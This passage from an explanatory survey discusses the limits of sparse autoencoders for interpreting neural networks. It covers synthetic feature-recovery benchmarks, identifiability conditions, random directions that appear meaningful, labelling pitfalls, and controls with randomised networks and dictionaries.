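BatchTopK fixes the total number of active features across a batch of inputs instead of the number for each input. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka SAEs also have to reconstruct the activation using only the first part of the dictionary. When all features occurred equally often, BatchTopK found only three of the 3,200. A feature counted as found if the cosine similarity was above 0.8.

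All four types explained about 71% of the variance in the unequal version, so good reconstruction didn't mean that an SAE had found the true features. This is partly because entirely wrong directions can give an accurate reconstruction if the encoder chooses well among them. In 100 dimensions, the closest of 3,200 random directions to any given point has a cosine similarity of about 0.34, so using it removes about 12% of the squared error (0.34²). Repeating this 20 times, each time with the direction closest to what remains, would remove roughly 90%.

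The figure of 7–9% also gives every feature equal weight, however rare. In the unequal version, the most common feature is active in about 6% of samples and the rarest in about one in 316,000. Korznikov and colleagues report that almost all the features the SAEs recovered were among the most frequent. Under the formula they used to set the frequencies, the top 7–9% of features account for 50–59% of all activity, and the top 43% account for about 99%. The SAEs did poorly mainly because they missed rare features. That still matters to anyone looking for a rare concept, such as a dangerous behaviour the network seldom shows.

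### Is the space too crowded?

An SAE can't be blamed for missing features that no method could find. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, give a rule from signal processing for the easier problem in which the directions are already known. To work out which k of m features are active, the number of dimensions n should satisfy

n ≥ C k log(m/k)

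where C is a constant. With 20 active features out of 3,200, k log(m/k) is about 102, and the space has 100 dimensions. The artificial data is therefore at the limit if C is 1 and beyond it if C is larger.

In a simplified case where exactly 20 features are active at strength 1, projecting the activation onto an absent feature typically gives about 0.45, positive or negative, purely because the features overlap. About 40 of the 3,180 absent features would have a projection of 1 or more, and a present feature would have a projection of 1 without interference. An encoder therefore can't reliably use projections to distinguish these absent features from present ones.

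Real SAEs usually work with more room. For their tests on real language models, Korznikov and colleagues trained dictionaries of 73,728 features on Gemma 2 2B, which has 2,304 dimensions. That is also 32 features per dimension. But with 160 active, one of their middle settings, k log(m/k) is about 980, less than half the number of dimensions. The artificial data had nearly three times as many active features per dimension. (Nobody knows how many true features Gemma has, so this compares the SAEs' settings and not the networks themselves.)

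The artificial test is therefore probably harsher than the conditions SAEs face in practice. But crowding can't be the whole explanation, because TopK recovered 99.9% of the features in the same space when they were equally frequent. Three of the four methods missed the directions even though the data contained enough information to find them.

### A larger and less crowded test

In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built artificial data that is less crowded but more like language in other ways. It has 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at once. Here k log(m/k) is about 210, so the data has 3.7 times as many dimensions as the rule requires with C = 1. The average feature has a cosine similarity of about 0.15 with its nearest neighbour.

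Many of the features form trees, like "animal", "dog" and "golden retriever". A narrower feature can be active only when the broader one is, and two branches from the same point can't be active together. Some features also tend to occur together for other reasons. The SAEs had only 4,096 features, to imitate the situation in real networks, which probably have more true features than any SAE trained on them.

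For each unit in the SAE, the researchers found the true feature with the most similar direction and checked how well the unit detected it. The best SAEs, which were of the Matryoshka type, had an average F1 score of about 0.88, while linear probes trained with the correct labels scored 0.97. The SAEs' score is much better than 7–9%, but it only measures how well their existing units match true features. It doesn't account for the thousands of true features that have no unit.

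Reconstruction quality was again a poor guide to how well an SAE's features matched the true ones. Matryoshka SAEs matched best, although they reconstructed the data relatively badly. Matching Pursuit SAEs had the best reconstructions but poor matches. They choose features one at a time, always taking the one closest to the part of the input not yet reconstructed, as in the calculation above. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the space more crowded, these SAEs reconstructed the data better but matched the true features less well.

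The researchers argue that these failures must come from the SAEs, since the data consists of linear features by design. That is a fair conclusion about this data, but SAEs could do better or worse on a real network, depending on how closely the data resembles one. The researchers acknowledge that they had to guess the number of features, how much the features overlap and how often they occur together.

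### The wrong number of active features

A single setting can also make an SAE go wrong. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) examines one such setting, the average number of features that an SAE allows to be active. Researchers usually treat the choice of this number as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, with no correct value.

Their smallest example has five true features at right angles, with two active on average. The fifth tends to occur with each of the other four. An SAE that allowed an average of two active features learned all five perfectly. When the average was 1.8, the SAE's units for the first four each took on some of the fifth feature's direction. The researchers had started this SAE at the correct answer, and training moved it away. When they instead made the fifth feature tend to be absent when the others were present, the four units took on a negative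 amount of its direction.

A simple case shows why this lowers the error. Suppose A and B are at right angles, both have strength 1, and B is present half the time A is. The SAE can use only one feature. If that feature points exactly along A, the squared error is 0 when A is alone and 1 when B is also present, which averages 0.5. Tilting the feature 32° towards B reduces the average error to about 0.19, even though the feature then matches A less closely.

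In a larger example with 50 true features, 11 of them active on average, an SAE that allowed 11 active features found all 50. With a limit of 18, the SAE learned many correct features and some mixtures. With a limit of five, every feature it learned was a mixture. Its squared error was still only 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features under the same limit, so selecting by reconstruction error would have favored the incorrect dictionary.

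This also limits what repeated runs can show, because a mixture may recur across runs if training pushes every SAE towards it. Recurrence is evidence that a feature isn't an accident of the random start, but it isn't evidence against a bias shared by all the runs.

Mixed features tend to point in more similar directions, so the researchers looked for the number of active features at which the directions overlapped least. In the artificial data, this method found the correct number. In Gemma 2 2B, the number it found coincided with the best results on tests with labelled data, and the researchers concluded that most commonly used SAEs allow too few active features. Nobody can check that conclusion against Gemma's true features, but the agreement with an independent test makes it more credible.

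### When there is only one answer

In some circumstances, the data allows only one dictionary. The order of the features and the scale of each direction are still arbitrary, but nothing else is. Hillar and Sommer prove that this holds if:

- every activation really is a sum of at most k features from a fixed set
- no two different combinations of up to k features give the same activation
- the data includes enough examples of every possible combination of k features
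- the learned dictionary reconstructs all the data exactly, also using at most k features at a time

Three feature directions spaced around a plane show why the limit k matters. If only one feature can be active at a time, every activation lies on one of three lines, which give the directions. If two can be active, activations can fall anywhere in the plane. Many other sets of three directions would then reconstruct every point exactly with at most two active, so exact reconstruction isn't enough to identify the original set.

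For 3,200 features with 20 active, one version of the guarantee requires 21 examples of each combination, or about 10⁵³ in total. The TopK result with equal frequencies shows that this much data suffices but is not always necessary.

*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* (2026) gives another sufficient condition, which limits the overlap between directions. If the directions are known and every pair has a cosine similarity below 1/(2K − 1), an activation made from at most K features has only one such description. For 20 active features, the limit is about 0.026. Typical nearest neighbours in Korznikov and colleagues' data have a similarity of about 0.34, far above the limit. SynthSAEBench doesn't meet the condition either. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that an SAE can recover the true features fully when they are so rare that almost every activation contains only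 one, but SAEs for language models have dozens or hundreds of features active at once.

Nelson and colleagues look for conditions that researchers could check on a trained SAE. They require the features that occur in the data to be distinct enough from each other, instead of checking every possible combination. The reconstruction also has to be accurate, and the features have to occur in varied combinations. If two concepts always appeared together at the same relative strength, for example, researchers couldn't tell from any amount of text whether they were one feature or two.

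## Why an arbitrary direction can seem to have a meaning

The examples that most strongly activate a direction can share an obvious theme even if the direction was picked at random rather than learned by an SAE. Researchers found this while studying neurons, years before SAEs became popular. Their results also apply to SAE features, because people usually name both neurons and features by looking at the inputs that activate them most strongly.

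### Random directions in image networks

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, pointed out that naming neurons in this way assumes that neurons are special. To test the assumption, they did the same with random directions. If φ(x) is the activation for image x, they looked for the images with the largest values of:

- φ(x) · eᵢ for neuron i, where eᵢ has a 1 in position i and zeros elsewhere
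- φ(x) · v for a random direction v

Szegedy and colleagues compared individual neurons with random directions in a network that recognises handwritten digits and in AlexNet, which recognises objects in photographs. They used images that the networks had not been trained on. The random directions seemed just as meaningful as the neurons. For example, the digits that most activated one neuron shared a round lower stroke, while those for one random direction shared a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning is in the space as a whole and not in individual neurons.

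They judged this by eye, without a score or a comparison with randomly chosen images. Some of their labels were also loose because they offered two alternatives, which makes a label easier to satisfy. For example, they described one neuron as sensitive to an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", and one random direction as sensitive to an upper straight stroke or a lower round one. They acknowledged that their analysis didn't explain how the network behaves on the rest of its inputs.

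### Rotating the axes

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced judgement by eye with a measurement. Swapping the neurons for random directions should leave about as many recognisable concepts as before if most directions are meaningful, but fewer if training lines concepts up with individual neurons.

They used images in which people had labelled 1,197 concepts, in most cases marking the exact pixels. For each neuron, they found the value that it exceeded at only 0.5% of image locations and marked the regions above that value. They then compared these regions with the labelled ones across the whole dataset:

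score = area in both regions / area in either region

A neuron counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the score was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size would pass if they shared about 8% of their area. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

They then applied a random rotation to the 256 neurons in one layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places. Each neuron's axis became a random mixture of all 256, but the layer lost no information, because a rotation can be undone. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Partial rotations caused smaller drops.

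Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two networks and found that fewer directions matched a concept in both. They also retrained the later layers of a network to work from rotated activations. Its accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.7%, compared with 51.9% when they retrained the same layers without a rotation. Taken together, the rotated directions were therefore about as useful to the network as the original ones, although far fewer of them matched a concept.

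One example suggests why Szegedy and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. The images that most strongly activated one rotated direction all seemed to show heads, but over the whole dataset the direction matched "head" less well than the best neuron did. Someone who looked only at those images would have missed the difference.

Neurons aren't necessarily the most interpretable directions. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, grouped similar activations in an image network and took a direction from each group. They scored these directions with an automated version of a test in which people see the images that activate a unit most and least, then choose which of two new images also activates it strongly. The new directions scored higher than the neurons. Directions other than neurons can therefore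 be interpretable, but that doesn't mean every direction is.

### One neuron, three themes

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar problem in text. BERT, a language model from Google, turns each sentence into a list of 768 numbers. The researchers ran it on 624,712 sentences from four collections: questions from the website Quora, two sets of Wikipedia text and a set of online novels.

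In the Quora collection, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia sets, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described characters taking something out of a pocket or a bag. Each theme would have made a convincing label for the neuron if the researchers had used only that collection.

To see how common such themes are, annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set contained the strongest examples for some direction or a random selection. Two annotators judged each set, and a pattern counted only if it fit at least three of the ten sentences.

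| Sentences shown | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Strongest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Chosen at random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

The samples are too small to show that neurons and random directions are equally interpretable, because the margin of error on the difference between 80% and 82% is about 20 percentage points. But the gap between random directions and random sentences is far too large to be due to chance. A clear theme in the ten sentences that activate a direction most strongly is therefore very weak evidence that the direction is special.

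This is consistent with the AlexNet result. The annotators accepted any pattern they could see in ten sentences, while Bau and colleagues tested a fixed list of concepts across a whole dataset. The 768 "neurons" are also positions in a layer's output. The architecture gives individual positions there less of a special role, so there was less reason to expect them to seem more meaningful than random directions.

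### Where the themes come from

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the changing themes to the geometry of the space. Each collection occupies its own region, and a linear classifier could tell the collections apart with high accuracy. The sentences that activate a direction most strongly lie at the far edge of each region, so they come from a different part of the space for each collection. Within a collection, these sentences share a theme because BERT places similar sentences close together.

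A few unusual sentences also appear in the top tens of many neurons. In the Quora collection, the 1% of sentences furthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten for 56 neurons. But the themes persisted even when the researchers removed the most distant 10% of sentences.

The paper distinguishes three ways in which BERT might represent a concept such as mathematics:

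- **Global:** moving along one direction leads to more and more sentences about mathematics, wherever the movement starts.
- **Dataset-level:** this happens only in the region occupied by one collection, such as the Quora questions.
- **Local:** sentences about mathematics form a cluster, but no direction leads to steadily more of them.

A local concept can still give a direction a convincing label, if the cluster happens to lie at the edge of the region.

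To look for global concepts, the researchers took 915 common tokens. For each neuron, they divided the sentences into fifths by activation and checked whether each token became steadily more or less frequent from one fifth to the next. Within a single collection, 23–30% of neuron-token pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% of pairs showed one in all four collections, and a few of those trends reversed between collections.

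If the fifths were in random order, a steady trend would appear by chance in 1.7% of pairs in one collection, but in only about one in 13 million pairs in all four. So some global directions seem to exist, but most trends in one collection do not carry over to the others. The tokens with the most consistent trends include common words such as "can", "is" and "are", which would be hard to spot as a theme in ten sentences.

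### A random direction with nearly pure examples

An invented example shows how a random direction can seem to stand for a concept. Suppose activations have 1,000 dimensions and background activity follows a standard normal distribution in every direction. One token in 100 also carries a concept, which adds a fixed vector of length 60 to that token's activation.

When tokens are projected onto a random direction, the background tokens have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The concept's tokens have the same standard deviation, but their mean is 60 times the cosine similarity between the random direction and the concept's direction. In 1,000 dimensions, that similarity has a standard deviation of 1/√1,000, so the concept's mean has a standard deviation of about 1.9 across random directions. For about one random direction in 15, the mean is at least 2.85.

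Let Q(z) be the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds z. When the shift is 2.85, the share of tokens above a threshold t that carry the concept is:

0.01 Q(t − 2.85) / [0.01 Q(t − 2.85) + 0.99 Q(t)]

| Threshold | Tokens above it that carry the concept | Concept's tokens that are above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 97% |
| 2 | 26% | 80% |
| 3 | 77% | 44% |
| 4 | 98% | 13% |

In a million tokens, about 1,250 with the concept and 31 without it would score above 4. The 20 highest-scoring tokens would almost certainly all have the concept, even though the direction was chosen at random and is 87° from the concept's own direction.

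The extremes look so pure because the tail of a normal distribution falls off quickly. A shift of 2.85 makes a token about 4,000 times as likely to exceed 4, which more than offsets the concept's rarity. Along the concept's own direction, its tokens would be centred on 60 and almost all the others would be below 5, so the two groups would hardly overlap.

With more concepts, more directions look meaningful. If there were 50 such concepts at right angles to each other, and no token carried more than one, about 97% of random directions would show a shift of at least 2.85 for at least one concept.

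The concept in this example is strong, since a typical background activation has a length of only about 32. If the concept's vector had a length of 20, only one random direction in 300,000 would show a shift of 2.85. The example therefore shows how the illusion can arise, but not how common it is in a real network.

The example also shows that a feature can be highly specific to a concept even when its direction is random. If an SAE's encoder subtracted 4 from the projection onto this random direction before applying ReLU, the resulting feature would have a specificity of 98%. Even its weakest activations would fall on the concept about 94% of the time. Only its sensitivity of 13% would suggest that something was wrong with the direction.

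### Too few examples, all of them strong

Lists of top examples show only the inputs that activate a unit most strongly, which are also the ones that look purest in the invented example. The critic of the name "Golden Gate Bridge feature" made a similar complaint.

Image networks show the same effect. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) labelled neurons automatically, then checked the labels for some of the most interpretable ones. The labels fitted the 0.1% of images that activated a neuron most, but images sampled from the top 1% and 5% often showed quite different concepts. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a neuron that responds most strongly to snow and more weakly to dogs, so a label based only on its top images would leave out dogs.

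The network may also use the lower activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) reports preliminary experiments in which a network used several parts of a neuron's activation range to make decisions.

Researchers can correct for this by sampling from the whole range and, as the bridge feature's critic suggested, stating how many activations each part contains. In the invented example, this would immediately reveal the problem with the random direction, because 94% of the tokens above 1 don't carry the concept. It wouldn't be enough for the version with a threshold of 4, where the researcher would also need to measure sensitivity.

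Klindt and colleagues made their prediction test harder by choosing images closer to the middle of the range. Accuracy fell for both neurons and the directions found by grouping, but the directions remained more accurate. This is more convincing evidence of their advantage than a comparison of top images would be.

### Labels that fit too easily

People are good at finding something a set of examples has in common, especially when they can decide what counts after seeing the examples. Suppose an annotator would accept any of 50 unrelated patterns, each present in 5% of sentences. The chance that a given pattern appears in at least three of ten random sentences is 1.2%, but the chance that at least one of the 50 does is about 44%.

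In the BERT study, annotators differed widely in how readily they saw patterns. One recorded 23 patterns for 40 directions, while another recorded 40 patterns for 25 directions. Still, loose standards can't explain most of the results, because the same annotators rarely agreed that there was a pattern in random sentences. When they found a pattern among the ten sentences that activated a direction most strongly, it fitted almost seven of them on average. The sentences usually did have something in common, but it was a mistake to assume that the direction represented it.

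Even a real theme can support several labels. The Quora sentences for neuron 221 are all questions that mention songs, contain the word "meaning" and have titles in nested quotation marks. Any of these properties might explain why the neuron responds.

Near-miss inputs, which have some of these properties but not others, can distinguish between the explanations. A question about the meaning of a painting keeps the wording but removes the song, and a question about who recorded a song does the opposite. Templeton and colleagues tested the code-error feature this way by putting the misspelling "rihgt" into ordinary English. Each near miss should be able to prove the label wrong, since more questions about the meaning of songs would only confirm what the first ten examples suggested.

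### The best of many features

Searching a large dictionary for the feature that best matches a set of labels can also mislead, because some features will fit almost any set of labels by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain appeared to respond because the standard analysis tested so many places without correcting for the number of tests. The paper describes similar results from neural networks with random weights.

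Searching over all possible directions is even riskier. Statisticians call the search for interesting-looking directions in a dataset "projection pursuit". *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) cites a proof that when the number of dimensions is at least the number of data points minus one, any chosen arrangement of points will appear in some two-dimensional view of the data. With BERT's 768 dimensions, this would apply to any collection of up to 769 sentences.

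When data points vastly outnumber dimensions, every direction through pure normal noise looks like normal noise, according to *Algorithmic threshold for high-dimensional projection pursuit I* (2026). The BERT collections had at least 76 sentences per dimension, and the researchers drew their directions at random, so a search for directions that make noise look structured can't explain the themes they found.

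Statistical corrections can limit false matches from a search. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, looked for features that help predict whether a film review is positive, using the 512 most active features from an SAE for Pythia-70M. The method works as follows:

1. Create an artificial copy of each feature that has the same correlations with the other features but contains no extra information about the label.
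2. Train one classifier on the features and the copies together.
3. Subtract the weight the classifier gives to each copy from the weight it gives to the original, ignoring signs.
4. Keep the features whose difference exceeds a threshold t.

The copies contain nothing useful, so differences below −t must be due to chance. Counting them gives an estimate of how many of the kept features are false matches. Enkhbayar set t so that no more than about 10% of the kept features should be false matches, which left 129 features.

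Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, but the test can't show that. A feature could fail because its link to the label is weak or because other features contain the same information. The guarantee also depends on treating the features' values as normally distributed, although SAE features are often exactly zero. Passing the test also doesn't justify naming a feature after a concept. The top-ranked feature fires on 74% of the sentences, so calling it "praise" would require separate evidence.

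A simpler protection is to write predictions down before testing them. A researcher can propose a label from one set of examples, record which new inputs should and shouldn't activate the feature, and run the test once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this kind of preregistration, which psychology adopted after many of its published findings failed to replicate. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses. Browsing a dictionary for interesting features is a good way to find candidates, as long as researchers don't test a label on the examples that suggested it.

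The paper also suggests comparing results with those from randomly rotated activations, which takes little compute because the network doesn't have to be retrained. If the original directions are no better than random, the chance that their result beats those from all 20 random rotations is 1 in 21, or just under 5%. For an SAE, the trained directions have to stay fixed while the activations rotate. Training a new SAE on the rotated activations would not be a test, because its loss depends only on distances and feature values, and rotating the dictionary along with the activations changes neither.

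### A narrow collection of text

None of these precautions helps if all the text comes from the same source. Someone could label neuron 221 using half of the Quora questions and correctly predict its behaviour on the other half, because both halves come from the same region of the space. But the label would not fit the Wikipedia sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing on several datasets. The datasets need to differ in ways that matter for the label. The Golden Gate Bridge feature passed a demanding version of this test, which used photographs and text in other languages. The "Olympic athletes" feature in Gemma 3 failed an easier version in which only the alphabet changed.

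Shi and colleagues point out that testing a label on a second collection of text can rule out a label that fits only the first, but can't show that the network uses the direction. In the invented example, the random direction would pass this test as long as the new text contained the same concept and the background stayed the same, because the shift of 2.85 would remain.

A label that fails on a second dataset may still be useful on the first. If neuron 221 reliably picks out questions about songs on Quora, someone who only needs to sort Quora questions can use it, even if it responds to something else on Wikipedia. The label would be misleading only if they assumed it described the neuron's behavior on all text.

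## Controls: random networks and partly random dictionaries

A control repeats a test in a case where the thing supposedly discovered can't be there. If the result is the same, the original result wasn't evidence of a discovery. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), by Adebayo and colleagues, is the best-known precedent in interpretability. It tested maps that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly led a network to its decision. One of its tests replaced the network's weights with random numbers and drew the map again. If the new map looks much the same, the original can't be explaining anything the network learned.

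An SAE feature depends on both the network that produces the activations and the SAE that splits them up, and researchers can randomise either one. A random network has learned nothing, so any feature that still looks meaningful must get its meaning from the text or the architecture. If only the SAE is random, the activations still reflect what the network learned, so a meaningful-looking feature shows only that the SAE needed little training to find it.

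### Random directions, PCA and ICA

The earliest comparisons kept the trained network and replaced the SAE's directions with others. In 2023, researchers used OpenAI's simulation method to score units from Pythia 70M, a small public language model. They compared SAE features with single neurons, random directions, and directions from two older statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. ICA looks for directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible.

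In an MLP layer, the SAE features scored higher than all the alternatives. The first 30 or so principal components tended to be highly interpretable, but neither the remaining 2,000 nor the ICA components were noticeably better than neurons.

The comparison could have been unfair because SAE features have a cutoff and plain directions don't. The encoder's offset is almost always negative, so small projections count as zero, which removes noise. As the earlier invented example showed, a strict enough cutoff can make even a random direction look specific to a concept. The researchers therefore gave the random directions a similar cutoff, but this didn't noticeably improve their scores. The SAE features also stayed ahead when the researchers removed their cutoffs, so their advantage seems to come mainly from the learned directions.

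The result was less clear in the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds to, where SAE features scored no higher than single positions in the list. The test mixed the passages that activated a unit most strongly with random ones, and some positions stay high throughout a passage, such as one full of numbers. The label "numeric values" is enough to tell such a passage from a random one, even if no one could use it to predict which tokens have the highest values. When the researchers scored the two kinds of passage separately, SAE features scored higher than single positions on both.

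### A network with shuffled weights

These comparisons don't show whether the features reflect the network or only the text. To test this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their one-layer network, which kept the weights' values but randomized their order. They then trained an SAE on the shuffled network's activations.

Many of the resulting features fire on a single token, such as "span", "file" or a full stop. This is expected, because every occurrence of "file" enters the network as the same list of numbers, called its embedding. Random weights still turn equal inputs into equal outputs, so the occurrences stay close together and the SAE can give them a feature. Other features fire on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as computer code. The team couldn't make much sense of these, and concluded that training gives the activations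 a richer structure than the text alone would.

On the automated scores, however, features from the shuffled network had a higher median than those from the trained network. This was because the shuffled network had more single-token features, and they fired on the same token even when weakly active, so a label like "the token 'file'" predicts their activity almost perfectly. Among the remaining features, those from the trained network scored higher, and those from the shuffled network scored about as badly as polysemantic neurons.

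Two other measures favoured the trained network. One was human ratings, partly because the rubric also covered a feature's effect on the output. The other was Claude's predictions of that effect, which were right 74% of the time for the trained network but no better than guessing for the shuffled one. Shuffling the output weights made that result almost inevitable, but it confirms that the test gives low scores when it should.

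### Random versions of larger models

A one-layer network is a very simple case. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, a paper accepted at the ICLR conference in 2026, ran similar controls on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on five versions of each model:

- the trained model
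- the model as it was before any training
- a copy with all its weights redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix
- a similar copy that kept the trained token embeddings
- a noise control, which was the trained model with a fresh list of random numbers in place of each token's embedding

In the noise control, the same word never looks the same twice, so its features should be impossible to explain.

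The SAEs had 64 features for every dimension of the activations and allowed 32 to be active at once. The researchers sampled 100 features from each SAE, had Llama 3.1 70B describe them, and scored the descriptions with fuzzing, in which a language model judges whether the right tokens are marked. The score was the AUC, so random guessing gives 0.5.

For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The noise control stayed close to 0.5, and five example features from it scored between 0.46 and 0.57. In smaller models, the random versions scored somewhat lower than the trained one. Detection scores and explained variance were broadly similar for trained and random versions.

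Training the SAEs on more data didn't change the pattern in the models where the researchers tried it. For a model with 1 billion parameters, sharply limiting the SAE, to two features per dimension and four active at once, made reconstruction clearly worse but produced similar automated scores.

Heap and colleagues say the 2023 study found that automated scores distinguish trained from random one-layer networks, but the study's appendix reports the opposite for the median score, as described above. The two sets of results therefore agree better than Heap and colleagues' description suggests. In both, a random network produces many simple token features, which receive high automated scores.

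A short calculation helps to explain why random weights don't destroy such features. Suppose an input x is a sum of a few features, with directions in the columns of a matrix D and strengths in a list z, so that x = Dz. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying by W changes the features' directions but not their strengths in z. If W keeps enough dimensions, an SAE can search for the same features after the multiplication as before.

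Random networks may also add sparse structure of their own. When Heap and colleagues passed word embeddings and matching random noise through a random two-layer network, both became easier to rebuild from a few components. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in random language models. But the noise control suggests that easy reconstruction isn't enough to produce features people can explain, and that the inputs also need some fixed relation to the words.

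### How many tokens a feature responds to

The random models' features look different from the trained model's when one reads the text that activates them. One feature from a randomised copy of Pythia 6.9B fires on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". Another fires on "Christian" in both "Hans Christian Anderson" and "Christian leaders". Both features respond to a string of letters regardless of its meaning in context.

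Heap and colleagues measured this with entropy. For each feature, they took the examples that activate it most strongly and calculated the share pₜ of its total activity that falls on each distinct token t. The entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

If all the activity falls on "Stark", the entropy is zero. If it is spread evenly over ten tokens, the entropy is log 10, or about 2.3 with natural logarithms.

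The entropy rose with depth in the trained models, but in the random models it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way. Among the example features from the trained Pythia 6.9B, the two from the first layer had entropies of 0.01 and 0.05 on the paper's scale, and the two from layer 24 had entropies of 0.74 and 0.45. Later layers of a trained model can combine what earlier layers have computed, so a feature there can respond to many words with something in common, but extra layers of random weights don't provide this benefit.

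Only the trained model had a group of features with both high entropy and high automated scores. High entropy alone does not indicate quality, because the noise control, whose features fire on unrelated words, also had consistently high entropy. One feature from the trained model's layer 20, with an entropy of 0.64 and a fuzzing score of 0.90, fires on parts of the names of Lena Dunham, Angelina Jolie and Olivia Colman. Its automatic label describes it only as responding to parts of surnames, although all five published examples are about film and television actors.

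Entropy is only a rough measure of abstractness, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. A feature that fired on "car", "cars" and "Car" would have higher entropy than one that fired only on "car", without being any more abstract. Some features of trained models are also no more abstract than those of random ones. For example, one from layer 4 fires on "slaughtered" and on the name of Slaughtneil, an Irish sports club.

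### Tests that random networks fail

Other measures separate trained from random networks more clearly. Gerasimov and colleagues found that far fewer features recur across SAE training runs when GPT-2 has random weights. They also scored features from both the trained and random networks with detection, and even features from the random network could score highly. A feature from the random network can have a label that predicts its activity well but no counterpart in an SAE from another training run.

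*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compares the geometry of dictionaries trained in the same way on the language model SmolLM2-135M and on a randomly initialised copy. Its measure equals 1 when a dictionary's directions are spread as evenly as possible. The dictionaries for the random copy scored between 1.004 and 1.007, and those for the trained model scored higher in all ten layers. The less even arrangement in the trained model's dictionaries therefore doesn't come from SAE training alone. The comparison covers only one pair of models, and a difference in geometry doesn't show that any particular feature matches a concept.

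Tests with labelled concepts also tend to pass the control. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for 175 concepts in the dimensions of language models, without an SAE, and counts a concept as found if its score is at least 0.75.

| Model | Average score, trained | Average score, random | Concepts found in the random version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.801 | 0.608 | 0 of 175 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.763 | 0.603 | 0 of 175 |
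| Mistral 7B | 0.844 | 0.679 | 11 of 175 |

The random versions still score above 0.5, which the paper attributes to similarities between token embeddings that persist despite the random weights. A search without labels found only one candidate feature in the three random models. It fired on "widely", "itched", "installed", "EqualTo" and "adding", which have no obvious connection.

The board-game study by Karvonen and colleagues had also found that random networks did much worse. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because board games differ from language. A typical concept in language is rare, and an SAE is designed to find rare features, but a useful chess concept such as a fork needn't be rare.

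The tests also differ, and this may matter more than the data. In fuzzing, the language model can choose any label that fits, so a label as simple as "the token 'Stark'" is acceptable. In the chess test, the feature had to match a property chosen in advance, and many of those properties require working out where the pieces are. The protein results fit this explanation, because the shuffled protein model's features matched only its input tokens, the amino acids.

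### Three partly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues, whose artificial data showed that an SAE can reconstruct activations well while missing most of the true features, also ran controls on real language models. They kept the trained network and fixed part of the SAE at random values. Besides the encoder, an SAE has a decoder, which holds the features' directions. The researchers trained three restricted versions:

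- **Frozen decoder:** the directions are random and never change. Training sets only the encoder.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder's weights are random and never change. Training sets the threshold for each feature and the directions.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** the directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. Training sets the encoder freely.

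The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 features and an average of 160 active at once. The researchers compared the versions on reconstruction, interpretability, probing and causal editing.

For probing, they used the SAEBench test, which measures accuracy, so guessing gives 0.5.

The causal editing test was RAVEL. For the sentence "Paris is in France", it replaces some of the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that people there speak French. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

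These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs, averaged over three training runs:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

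To test interpretability, GPT-4o-mini described 200 features from each version, then used each description to sort 100 passages, half of which activated the feature. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the soft-frozen one 0.88. The frozen decoder also did well, according to the researchers. With the frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

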